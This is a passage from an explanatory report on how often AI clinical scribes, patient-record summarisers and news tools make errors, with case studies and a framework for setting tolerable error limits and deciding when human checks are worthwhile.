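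The 79.0% is a share of the candidates that Opus 5 proposed, not the scribes' error rate. The two instructions are also deliberately far apart, and a hospital's own standard would probably fall between them. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5.5 on its own found errors in twice as many notes as Opus 5 did with the same strict instruction.

The lenient review upheld all 134 candidates that the strict panel had upheld and added 889 more, so the two disagree only about those 889. Whether many of these count as errors depends on what a clinic wants from its notes. For example, the strict panel upheld only 4.3% of candidates involving text under the wrong heading, presumably because the information was correct and available, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. An allergy in the wrong section may be harmless if a doctor reads the whole note, but dangerous if they read only the allergy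 list.

Omissions are especially sensitive to the standard because identifying one always involves judging what is important. In the full audit, the strict panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. One reason is that the panel rejected a claimed omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections in a sample. This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the audit's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

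Scribe vendors have also found that measured error rates depend on what counts as an error and who checks the notes. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor whose rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. Another reported errors in 24.4% of notes according to an automated reviewer and 6.2% according to clinicians working without help.

An error rate published without its review standard is close to meaningless, and two rates are comparable only if the reviewers applied the same standard to the same unit. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, using AI models instructed to reject doubtful errors. In the Davis pilot, busy physicians rating their own notes reported omissions in 18%. Both rates are per note, but the review standards differed, so the close agreement may be a coincidence.

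### A hundred emergency department summaries

Summaries of written records avoid the problem of mishearing. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise the notes of 100 patients discharged from a San Francisco emergency department. They told the models not to add any information. Two emergency medicine residents then compared each summary with the original note. Both models date from 2023, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

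| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (contradicts the original) | 10% | 36% |
| Fabrication (not in the original) | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

GPT-4 had lower rates of inaccuracy and fabrication, but its omission rate did not improve similarly. Its summaries were shorter, at a median of 235 words against about 370, which left less room for detail. It most often left out findings from the physical examination. Inaccuracies and fabrications were more common in the plan for after the visit. One summary gave the provisional plan from a change of shift, which was to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, although the final decision was that the patient could safely go home.

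The most common type of fabrication resulted partly from how the notes had been prepared. Before the study, the hospital had used software to remove identifying details, and the software had sometimes removed medical words too. GPT-4 filled 15 of these gaps with guesses such as "headache". Many other fabrications were routine instructions about follow-up or when to return, which were often appropriate for the patient but absent from the note. Excluding these two groups raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

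The guesses at missing words are worth counting, even though a hospital would not normally give a model a note with words missing. Gaps do occur in ordinary recordings, and a scribe made a similar guess when it supplied an aspirin allergy for an inaudible answer. One of the guesses was also the most dangerous error in the study. GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

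Most of the other errors mattered far less. A senior emergency physician rated the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Only three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and the other of a patient's eye pressure measurement.

In the scribe audit, by contrast, 476 of 617 graded findings were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. This does not show that scribes make more dangerous errors than GPT-4 did, because Fox and colleagues removed most minor errors before grading, while Williams and colleagues graded everything the residents found. Williams and colleagues also relied on a single physician, who rated the errors after the main study.

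### Errors in live use

Studies in real clinics test scribes under more realistic conditions, but researchers rarely compare the notes with recordings. In one such trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, a rival scribe, Nabla, or a control group. HealthDay reported that Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. Users of both products reported less exhaustion from work.

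Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. These scores cannot be converted into an error rate, since "occasionally" could mean every tenth note to one physician and every hundredth to another. They also cover only the errors that physicians noticed. The trial recorded one mild adverse event across more than 48,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring about immediate harm, but a wrong entry in a patient's history may cause no harm until another doctor relies on it months later. UCLA Health notes that the trial took place at one academic centre over a relatively short time.

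UK general practitioners reported more frequent errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of users said they saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than their usual ones.

Patients sometimes notice errors that their clinicians have missed. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, collected 44 accounts from the public there for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, who had a communication disability, read notes that did not match what they had meant to say. A third found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. In August, Stanciuc described further cases from Healthwatch's warning, including a note that a doctor had told a patient to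 keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These accounts come from people who chose to send them in, so they do not show how common errors are and could easily understate the problem. Of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that a scribe had been used. In many cases none had been, but patients who do not know about a scribe have no reason to blame it for a strange sentence in their record.

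Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians do. The software did slightly better on fabrications in the comparison by Asgari and colleagues, but people did better in others. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's evaluation that found fabrications in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The US Veterans Health Administration led a test of 11 scribes on recordings of five simulated visits, which included accented speech, background noise and speakers in masks, according to NEJM Clinician. Fox and colleagues report that the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. But the people in that test wrote from recordings and did not have to care for a patient at the same time, so a doctor who writes up a busy clinic from memory at the end of the day might do worse.

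### Summaries drawn from the patient record

Some tools summarise a patient's existing record, which can contain hundreds of notes. These tools must first select what to read, and a fact they do not retrieve cannot appear in the summary.

TechTarget reported that 11 hospital physicians at Stanford spent ten weeks using a system that drafted summaries of hospital stays each night with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates, missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. Some of the missing events happened after the system wrote its overnight draft, and some laboratory results were stored outside the notes it used, so a better language model would not have fixed either problem.

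NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, tried an AI summary tool built into Epic on 100 admissions. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in summaries written by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

A larger evaluation of an Epic tool, by Bodanki and colleagues, appeared in August 2026 and covered 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint. The researchers built a detector that splits a summary into small factual statements and flags those it classifies as fabricated. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, an average of about seven flagged statements out of 60 per summary.

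How many of the seven were really wrong depends on the detector's accuracy. In a test of 295 statements from only five summaries, it agreed with physicians on 96.95% and disagreed on nine, or about 3%. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held elsewhere, roughly a quarter of the flags would be mistaken and the fabrication rate would be closer to 9%. If the detector had missed fabrications instead, the true rate would be higher than 11.79%, and five summaries are too few to show which is the case.

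The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, so a good summary could leave most of them out, and Yesil Science may be too harsh in calling this cherry-picking. But to be sure that nothing important was missing, a reviewer would have to read the unused notes too, because an allergy might be recorded only there.

Generating a summary again often changed its content. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. A clinician who has checked one summary therefore cannot vouch for another that a colleague generates for the same patient.

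## How news texts go wrong, and how often

An ambient scribe's draft goes to a clinician who was in the room and has to sign it. News has no such fixed check, so who could catch an error depends largely on how the text is produced and published. A journalist may read a generated text before publication, or a publisher's system may release it without human review. An outside company's software may also generate text from a publisher's work without the publisher ever seeing the result.

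| How the text reaches the reader | Example | Who could catch an error first | Who can correct it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist or editor reads it before publication | A story that uses material from an AI tool | The reporter and the editors | The publisher |
| The publisher's system releases it automatically, or makes one for each user | A personalised podcast | Only software, since testers hear just a sample | The publisher, if a user reports the error |
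| An outside assistant or phone writes it from publishers' work | A chatbot's answer, a summary of news alerts | Nobody at the publisher | The outside company |

These categories can overlap. For example, a summary at the top of an article may go out automatically, and the article's reporter may read it a minute later. The evidence is also uneven, because journalists have tested assistants systematically, while most of what is known about edited text comes from errors somebody happened to notice.

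### Errors that editors let through

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times attributed a false quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. It called members of parliament who had left his party for the governing Liberals "turncoats" who should "resign their seats tonight". *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) gives the newspaper's explanation. Its Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and the tool returned a link to a video of a speech along with its own summary of his comments, which looked like quotations from the speech.

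The reporter could have caught the error by watching the video. The newspaper's policy also requires editors to review anything produced with generative AI, but an editor who read only the article would have had little reason to suspect the quotation, since an opposition leader might well say such a thing about defectors. A reader caught the error when she looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the quotation. The day after publication, she asked the reporter on Bluesky where it came from.

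The correction came on 1 May, 16 days after her question. A spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. By then the quotation had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

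Even people who know the source well can miss an error. The newspaper group McClatchy has a tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that one such rewrite, in the Sacramento Bee in April 2026, mixed up the experiences of different accusers in a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. The original story's reporters had reviewed the rewrite and missed the mistake. The newspaper later removed the line without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive gave a milder account, saying that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor later thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

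Other cases resemble that of the scribe that invented an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes in the press, includes an article in the Danish newspaper Berlingske with made-up experts and quotations. A journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarise experts' comments from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and produced comments anyway.

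A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica tried to extract exact quotations from an engineer's blog post with an AI tool, which refused to process it. He then pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. A paraphrase from that exchange ended up in his notes, and he published it as the engineer's own words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the article also carried a second journalist's byline.

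None of these cases gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed. One case on Tobitt's list comes closer. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used AI summaries of reports to write some of his blog posts about journalism. A journalist at NRC, which he had once edited, checked the blog and found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts, or 28%. This was far more than Vandermeersch had noticed, since he said he had spotted AI-generated quotations in two articles. However, unverifiable quotations are not always invented, and one writer's habits are weak evidence about newsrooms in general.

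### Bloomberg's corrections and its 99%

Bloomberg, a financial news company, puts AI-written bullet-point summaries on its articles. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the company had corrected at least three dozen of its 2025 summaries by late March. In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump would announce US tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Many of Bloomberg's customers trade on its news, and some will read only the bullet points.

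Bloomberg responded that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. A 1% failure rate can still mean many substandard summaries when the volume is high. If Bloomberg published 2,000 summaries a day, a figure assumed here only for the arithmetic, 20 a day would fall short, or 1,400 over ten weeks. In that case, 36 corrections would be about one for every 39 substandard summaries.

The two counts measure different things, so they need not match. A summary that is clumsy or leaves out the main point can fall short of an editorial standard without being false, and a publisher would not normally issue a correction for that. An editor may also remove a bad summary before publication or quietly afterwards, as the Sacramento Bee did with its faulty line. The remaining failures would be errors that nobody noticed, and neither of Bloomberg's figures shows how many there were.

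The corrections therefore give a minimum for the number of faulty summaries. The 1% could overstate or understate the share of false ones, depending on what the standard covered and how Bloomberg checked it. That share would be less than one in 3,000 if the 36 corrected summaries were the only false ones among the assumed 140,000, and one in 100 if all the failures were factual errors.

### A separate podcast for every listener

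Everyone who opens a Bloomberg article, including its writer, can see any error in its summary. The Washington Post's "Your Personal Podcast", launched in its mobile app in December 2025, has no such shared text. AI hosts present Post stories that the system chooses automatically based on each user's reading history, according to WBHM's *Is The Washington Post’s new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?*. Users can also change the mix of topics and the hosts. If a script contains an invented quotation, perhaps only one person will hear it.

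*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that the newspaper's staff found mistakes within 48 hours of the podcasts' release. Some were only mispronunciations. The more serious errors were invented or misattributed quotations and sources' opinions presented as the newspaper's own position. A listener would have to read the original article to discover these.

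The company had known that many scripts were poor. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, describes an internal review with three rounds of tests, in which testers judged between 68% and 84% of scripts unfit to publish. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to improve the results much without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the tool, with a label warning that it was a work in progress and could make errors.

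The company told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, because it wanted as complete a list of problems as possible, so these failure rates are not rates of factual error. As in the scribe audit, the review standard explains some of the result. But even if testers merely had doubts about half the scripts they failed in the best round, about a third of all scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

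The Post's figures also can't be compared with Bloomberg's 1%. Bloomberg was describing summaries of single articles and did not explain what standard it used, while the Post's testers looked for every possible problem in longer scripts that combined several stories.

The Post used both human testers and a scoring algorithm, built by its product team, that covered factual accuracy, attribution, the hosts' tone and how engaging the podcast was, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. A high score for tone does not make a quotation accurate, and scripts with false quotations still reached users.

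The product team evidently accepted a failure rate that the newsroom found too high. The company defended the podcast as a trial version. A spokesperson said that digital products go through design, prototyping and a beta stage, and that the company launches only those that succeed with customers. One of the newspaper's own editors found it "truly astonishing" that the release had gone ahead, and wanted the company to withdraw the tool immediately.

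TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the Post kept the podcasts going. The newspaper was still experimenting with them in May 2026, according to *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a Me, Myself, and AI interview with its chief technology officer. Keeping the podcasts going does not mean that the scripts improved.

### When outside software retells the news

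Publishers have the least control when another company's software rewrites their work. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed several BBC news alerts into one notification. The notification appeared to be a BBC report that the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, a US health insurer, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple restored them later that year as an optional feature with a warning.

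A phone summarises whichever alerts have accumulated on it, so editors do not see the summary that appears under their publication's name. They could not have stopped the false notification or corrected it on readers' phones.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports the largest study of such errors. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. All of them asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added their own. The organisers based the shared questions on what people had searched for and did not try to trick the assistants.

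Journalists at the broadcasters then rated each answer for accuracy, including that of quotations, and for sourcing, meaning whether the pages it cited supported its claims. They also judged whether the answer separated opinion from fact, gave enough context and avoided adding opinions in the broadcaster's name. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They did not know which assistant had written the answer, according to DW (2025), the website of a German broadcaster that took part.

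The study covered more than 3,000 answers, but its main percentages come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31%, and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

| Answers with a significant issue | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
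| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the totals considerably. Without it, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing problem falls from 31% to about 18%. The four assistants had nearly equal rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Overall, about 20% of answers had an important error. This is the closest of these figures to an output error rate, since an answer with a bad citation can still be true.

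The broadcasters' wording may have increased the sourcing problems, because each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Gemini often attributed its answers to the broadcaster but linked to other sites or to nothing. The EBU suggests that this may have been a response to the request, which few ordinary users would make. The request probably affected the accuracy figure less, though an assistant that looks for one broadcaster's articles may use an old one.

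The reviewers also had an interest in the result, because their employers compete with assistants for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but the journalists still knew that every answer came from AI. However, a broadcaster's own journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misreports its work.

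### Old news and hard questions

Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. In another answer, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. Such an answer can match the page it cites and still be false, so software that compares the two would miss the error unless it also checked the page's date.

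Assistants also combined articles from different days of a developing story. For the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of answers had a significant issue, even with sourcing problems excluded. The rate was highest (48%) for whether Trump was starting a trade war and lowest (9%) for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Readers can therefore guess to some extent which answers to doubt, but many would not think to check a fact as simple as the number of World Cup hosts.

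The answers gave little warning that they might be wrong. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions. The EBU cites a similar trend in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots in those tests declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. An assistant that always answers is more convenient, but it also answers questions it should have declined, often in the same confident tone.

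Readers are unlikely to check the answers themselves. The journalists' feedback suggested that verifying a single answer could take several hours, partly because the citations were poor. In answering a question about the Gulf of Mexico, one assistant listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about mumps.

### Whether the assistants have improved

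The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024, and the two sets of BBC results allow a rough comparison. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. With these sample sizes, the overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy issues could be. Most of the accuracy improvement came from Gemini (46% to 25%), while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

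The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some progress. But the questions for the second round had to be set further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still changing, which are the hardest for assistants.

The percentages are a poor guide to current products because the ChatGPT and Gemini answers came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have replaced. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but the 2025 figures still accompanied its campaign for stricter rules in July 2026, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

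A newer test gives a more favourable picture of chatbots, but it measured something different. The US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This doesn't show that the 20% has fallen, because a system can recognise well-known propaganda and still misreport an ordinary article.

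The poor result for search summaries matters because far more people see them than use chatbots for news, according to the surveys by Simon and the Reuters Institute. The EBU considered including Google's search summaries but left them out because they often did not appear for current news questions.

### Words put in a named person's mouth

In the EBU study, 1,053 answers contained direct quotations, and 12% of these answers had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three faulty quotations. Two, attributed to a trade union and the city council, appear to be invented. In the third, Perplexity changed the union leader's statement that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to say that they could not "withstand drastic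 pay reductions".

That last sentence would be acceptable as a paraphrase. Language models paraphrase when they summarise, and the false Poilievre quotation and the one in Ars Technica both began as summaries or paraphrases. A model generates quotation marks in the same way as any other token, and nothing in that process requires the words between them to match the source. But readers take a quotation as the speaker's exact words, while they allow for some looseness in a summary.

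Even a quotation that roughly fits a person's views can do harm. Opponents may attack the person for it, and supporters may expect them to act on it. In the speech that the New York Times later quoted, Poilievre wanted constituents to be able to petition to remove a member who switched parties. In the false quotation, he instead demanded, in much harsher language, that the members resign that night. The person quoted may also be the only one who knows at once that the words are false, and Cyca asks what happens when that person does not want to challenge a powerful newspaper.

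Generated news texts can also attribute a real quote to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky when it reported that he had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited named the minister. An editor who searched the article for the phrase would find it, so the editor also has to check who said it.

False attribution to a publisher does similar damage. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's work, 15% misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. Perplexity wrote that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic "according to Czech Radio", but Czech law neither bans nor expressly permits it. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as a serious report. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it wrote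 that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Some assistants made up links to articles on broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive topic would think NRK had removed the article without explanation. Readers can then lose trust in a publisher because of an article it never published. In a BBC survey of UK adults that the EBU cites, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

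## What error rates are tolerated, and how a limit can be set

Before a hospital or newspaper can decide whether to use a system with an error rate of 5% or 30%, someone has to decide how many errors are too many. The simplest rule would be a numerical limit, such as no more than one dangerous error per 1,000 notes. NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator have both published guidance on ambient scribes, but neither document sets such a limit. The guidance relies largely on clinicians to check each note.

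### Rules that require a check, not a rate

The only performance figure in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is 99.9%, an example target for system availability. A scribe could meet that target and still produce inaccurate notes. Hospitals and general practices choose their own accuracy measures. NHS England tells them to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, to have users approve each output, and to audit notes once the scribe is in use. They should also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

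Suppliers can apply to join NHS England's national *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. They submit evidence of benefit in the NHS, an account of how they monitor performance and a video of what the product can do. The public notice gives no maximum error rate. Suppliers declare their own compliance, and NHS England checks that the paperwork is complete but does not endorse any product. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in England. Each buyer sets its own measures, so one hospital could accept a product that another would reject based on the same notes.

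Clinicians keep full responsibility for the accuracy of the record and must check and correct an ambient scribe's output before adding it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). In effect, the rule allows any number of errors in the draft but no known errors in the signed note.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, also relies on clinician review. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it, not on its error rate. A scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, but an identical product is a device if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe that saves notes and orders tests without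 a clinician's review is also a device. The MHRA recognises hallucination as a hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before relying on warnings, but it doesn't say by how much.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that responsibility for inaccurate notes would now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and NHS trusts. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, replied in *Ambient voice technology regulation* that scribes should not face the same requirements as software that reads diagnostic images, and that trusts remain free to set their own conditions of purchase. A trust could therefore write a maximum error rate into its contract. Medical device status alone would not set such a limit. It would not guarantee an outside test either, because manufacturers need certification from an approved body only for devices in class IIa and above, and the NHS registry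 requires class I.

The newsroom cases are similar. The New York Times sets a procedure, requiring editors to review anything produced with generative AI. Bloomberg's 99% is the share of summaries that met its standards, and it does not commit Bloomberg to withdrawing them if the share falls. The Washington Post's product team recommended releasing its podcasts after testers had failed at least 68% of the scripts in every round, so any limit on errors it had in mind was high.

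### Twenty points out of 530

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, measured accuracy but set no minimum for it when scoring companies that wanted to sell AI scribes to the province's doctors. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Companies needed 371 points in total, so one that scored zero for accuracy could still be approved.

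Supply Ontario awarded the 20 points for accuracy by sending every company the same two simulated recordings and having medical professionals assess the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine included invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the notes. The approved companies still averaged 12 of the 20 points.

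The auditor general recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the extra weight for accuracy but agreed to introduce minimum thresholds in future purchases.

A threshold is useful only if the test can reliably show whether a product meets it. A scribe that makes a serious error in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance of producing two notes without one (0.7 × 0.7). The companies also produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to attest that the notes were unedited. A strict limit requires a far larger test. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one note in 1,000, a buyer would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors. This may be one reason authorities prefer to require procedures.

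### Likelihood and severity

A single limit for all errors would also be too strict for some and too lax for others. Clinical safety work deals with this by assessing each hazard separately. NHS England requires hospitals to keep a hazard log, which lists the ways a product could lead to harm, and to write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the product is safe enough to use.

Safety teams commonly grade each hazard with a risk matrix. They estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, then look up the required action for that combination in a grid. Many grids have five levels each for likelihood and severity. The simplified one below has three, and its boundaries are invented for illustration.

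| Likelihood of harm | Minor harm | Serious harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 notes | Reduce the risk | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | Acceptable | Reduce the risk | Unacceptable |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce the risk |

Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm, which is usually much lower than the likelihood of error. Suppose a scribe sometimes leaves out a penicillin allergy. Clinicians catch 60% of these errors, and only one in 100 of the rest causes serious harm, because most patients won't be given penicillin before someone corrects the record. To keep serious harm to 1 in 100,000 notes, the scribe can make this error in at most 0.25% of drafts (0.0025 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.00001).

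Now suppose the scribe sometimes greets Mrs Khan as Mr Khan in a letter. Clinicians again catch 60% of these errors, and every one they miss causes minor annoyance. Under the same grid, minor harm is acceptable in up to 1 in 100 letters, so the limit for this error is 2.5%, ten times the limit for missing allergies.

These limits are only as reliable as the estimates used to set them. If one in ten missed allergy errors caused serious harm instead of one in 100, the limit would drop to 0.025%. Taylor et al. and Asgari et al. had clinicians grade how severe the harm from errors could be, but a hospital must still estimate how often an error leads to that harm. The same error can also belong in different columns, since a wrong name is a nuisance in a greeting but dangerous if it puts the note in another patient's record.

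A matrix can also hide the total risk because it grades hazards one at a time. Twenty hazards that each cause serious harm in just under 1 in 100,000 notes would each be rated acceptable, but together they could cause serious harm in almost 1 in 5,000 notes.

### When a check is worth its cost

A risk matrix does not show whether checking an output is worth the time. For that, a clinic or newsroom can compare the cost of checking with the harm that the check prevents. The calculation needs four quantities:

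- *p* is the chance that the output contains an error.
- *h* is the cost of the harm if nobody catches the error.
- *r* is the share of errors that the check catches.
- *c* is the cost of checking one output.

Without a check, the expected cost per output is *p* × *h*. With a check, it is *c* plus the harm from the errors that the check misses, *p* × *h* × (1 − *r*). Checking is therefore worthwhile when

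*p* × *h* × *r* > *c*

The break-even error rate is *c* / (*h* × *r*), where *c* is the burden of one check, *h* is the harm from one missed error, and *r* is the share of errors that checking catches. Below that rate, the burden of checking is greater than the harm it prevents. Both can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same one. If a check takes two minutes and counts as 1, then *h* = 1,000 means a missed error is as bad as losing about 33 hours of a clinician's time, and *h* = 20 means it is as bad as losing 40 minutes. The table gives the break-even rate for checks that catch different shares of errors.

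| Cost of the harm (*c* = 1) | Check catches 30% | Check catches 60% | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| *h* = 100 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| *h* = 20 | 17% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| *h* = 1 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

With a check that catches 60% of errors, checking for the most harmful kind is worthwhile even if only one output in 500 contains such an error. For an error with *h* = 20, checking is worthwhile only if more than about one output in 12 is wrong. In the bottom row, the harm from an error is no greater than the burden of checking, so checking would not be worthwhile even if every output were wrong. Most automated commentary on golf shots probably belongs in that row.

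In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the rated notes had an error with serious potential for harm. If *h* is 1,000 and clinicians catch 60% of such errors, this rate is about 32 times the break-even rate. Checking every note would still be worthwhile if *h* were 100, so the case for checking clinical notes does not depend on a precise value for the harm.

Most outputs can contain several kinds of error, and one check covers them all. Suppose 0.1% of notes have an error with *h* = 1,000 and 5% have one with *h* = 20. If the check catches 60% of errors, both rates are below their break-even points. But the check prevents an average of 0.6 units of harm per note from each kind, or 1.2 in total, which is more than its cost of 1. A hospital that considered each kind separately would wrongly decide not to check.

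Even if the check is worthwhile, the system may not be worth using. At the Davis rate, with *h* = 1,000, the errors that clinicians miss would still account for an average of about 21 units per note, and the check would add 1. The hospital has to compare those 22 units with the time the scribe saves and with the harm from errors in the notes clinicians would otherwise write.

### Who pays for a missed error

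The break-even rule assumes that the same person spends the time checking and suffers the harm from errors. In a clinic, the clinician spends the time and the patient suffers the harm. If a hospital expects to bear only a tenth of a harm worth 1,000, it will act as if *h* were 100. Its break-even rate rises from 0.17% to 1.7%, and it may not check some outputs that patients would want checked.

Legal liability can make an organisation that uses a text generator pay for some of the harm from its errors. NHS England warns that a trust may remain liable for harm from a scribe because the trust can't delegate its duty of care to a supplier, though NHS England describes this area of law as largely uncharted. With news assistants, the expense of checking is more separate from the harm of errors. The company that runs the assistant would pay for the checks, while much of the harm from a false quotation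 falls on the person misquoted, the publisher and the reader.

Lost trust is hard to include in *h*. A false quotation can make readers doubt a newspaper's accurate articles too, and the tenth error may do more damage than the first. The rule also assumes that checking never introduces errors, but a tired reviewer can change a correct dose to a wrong one.

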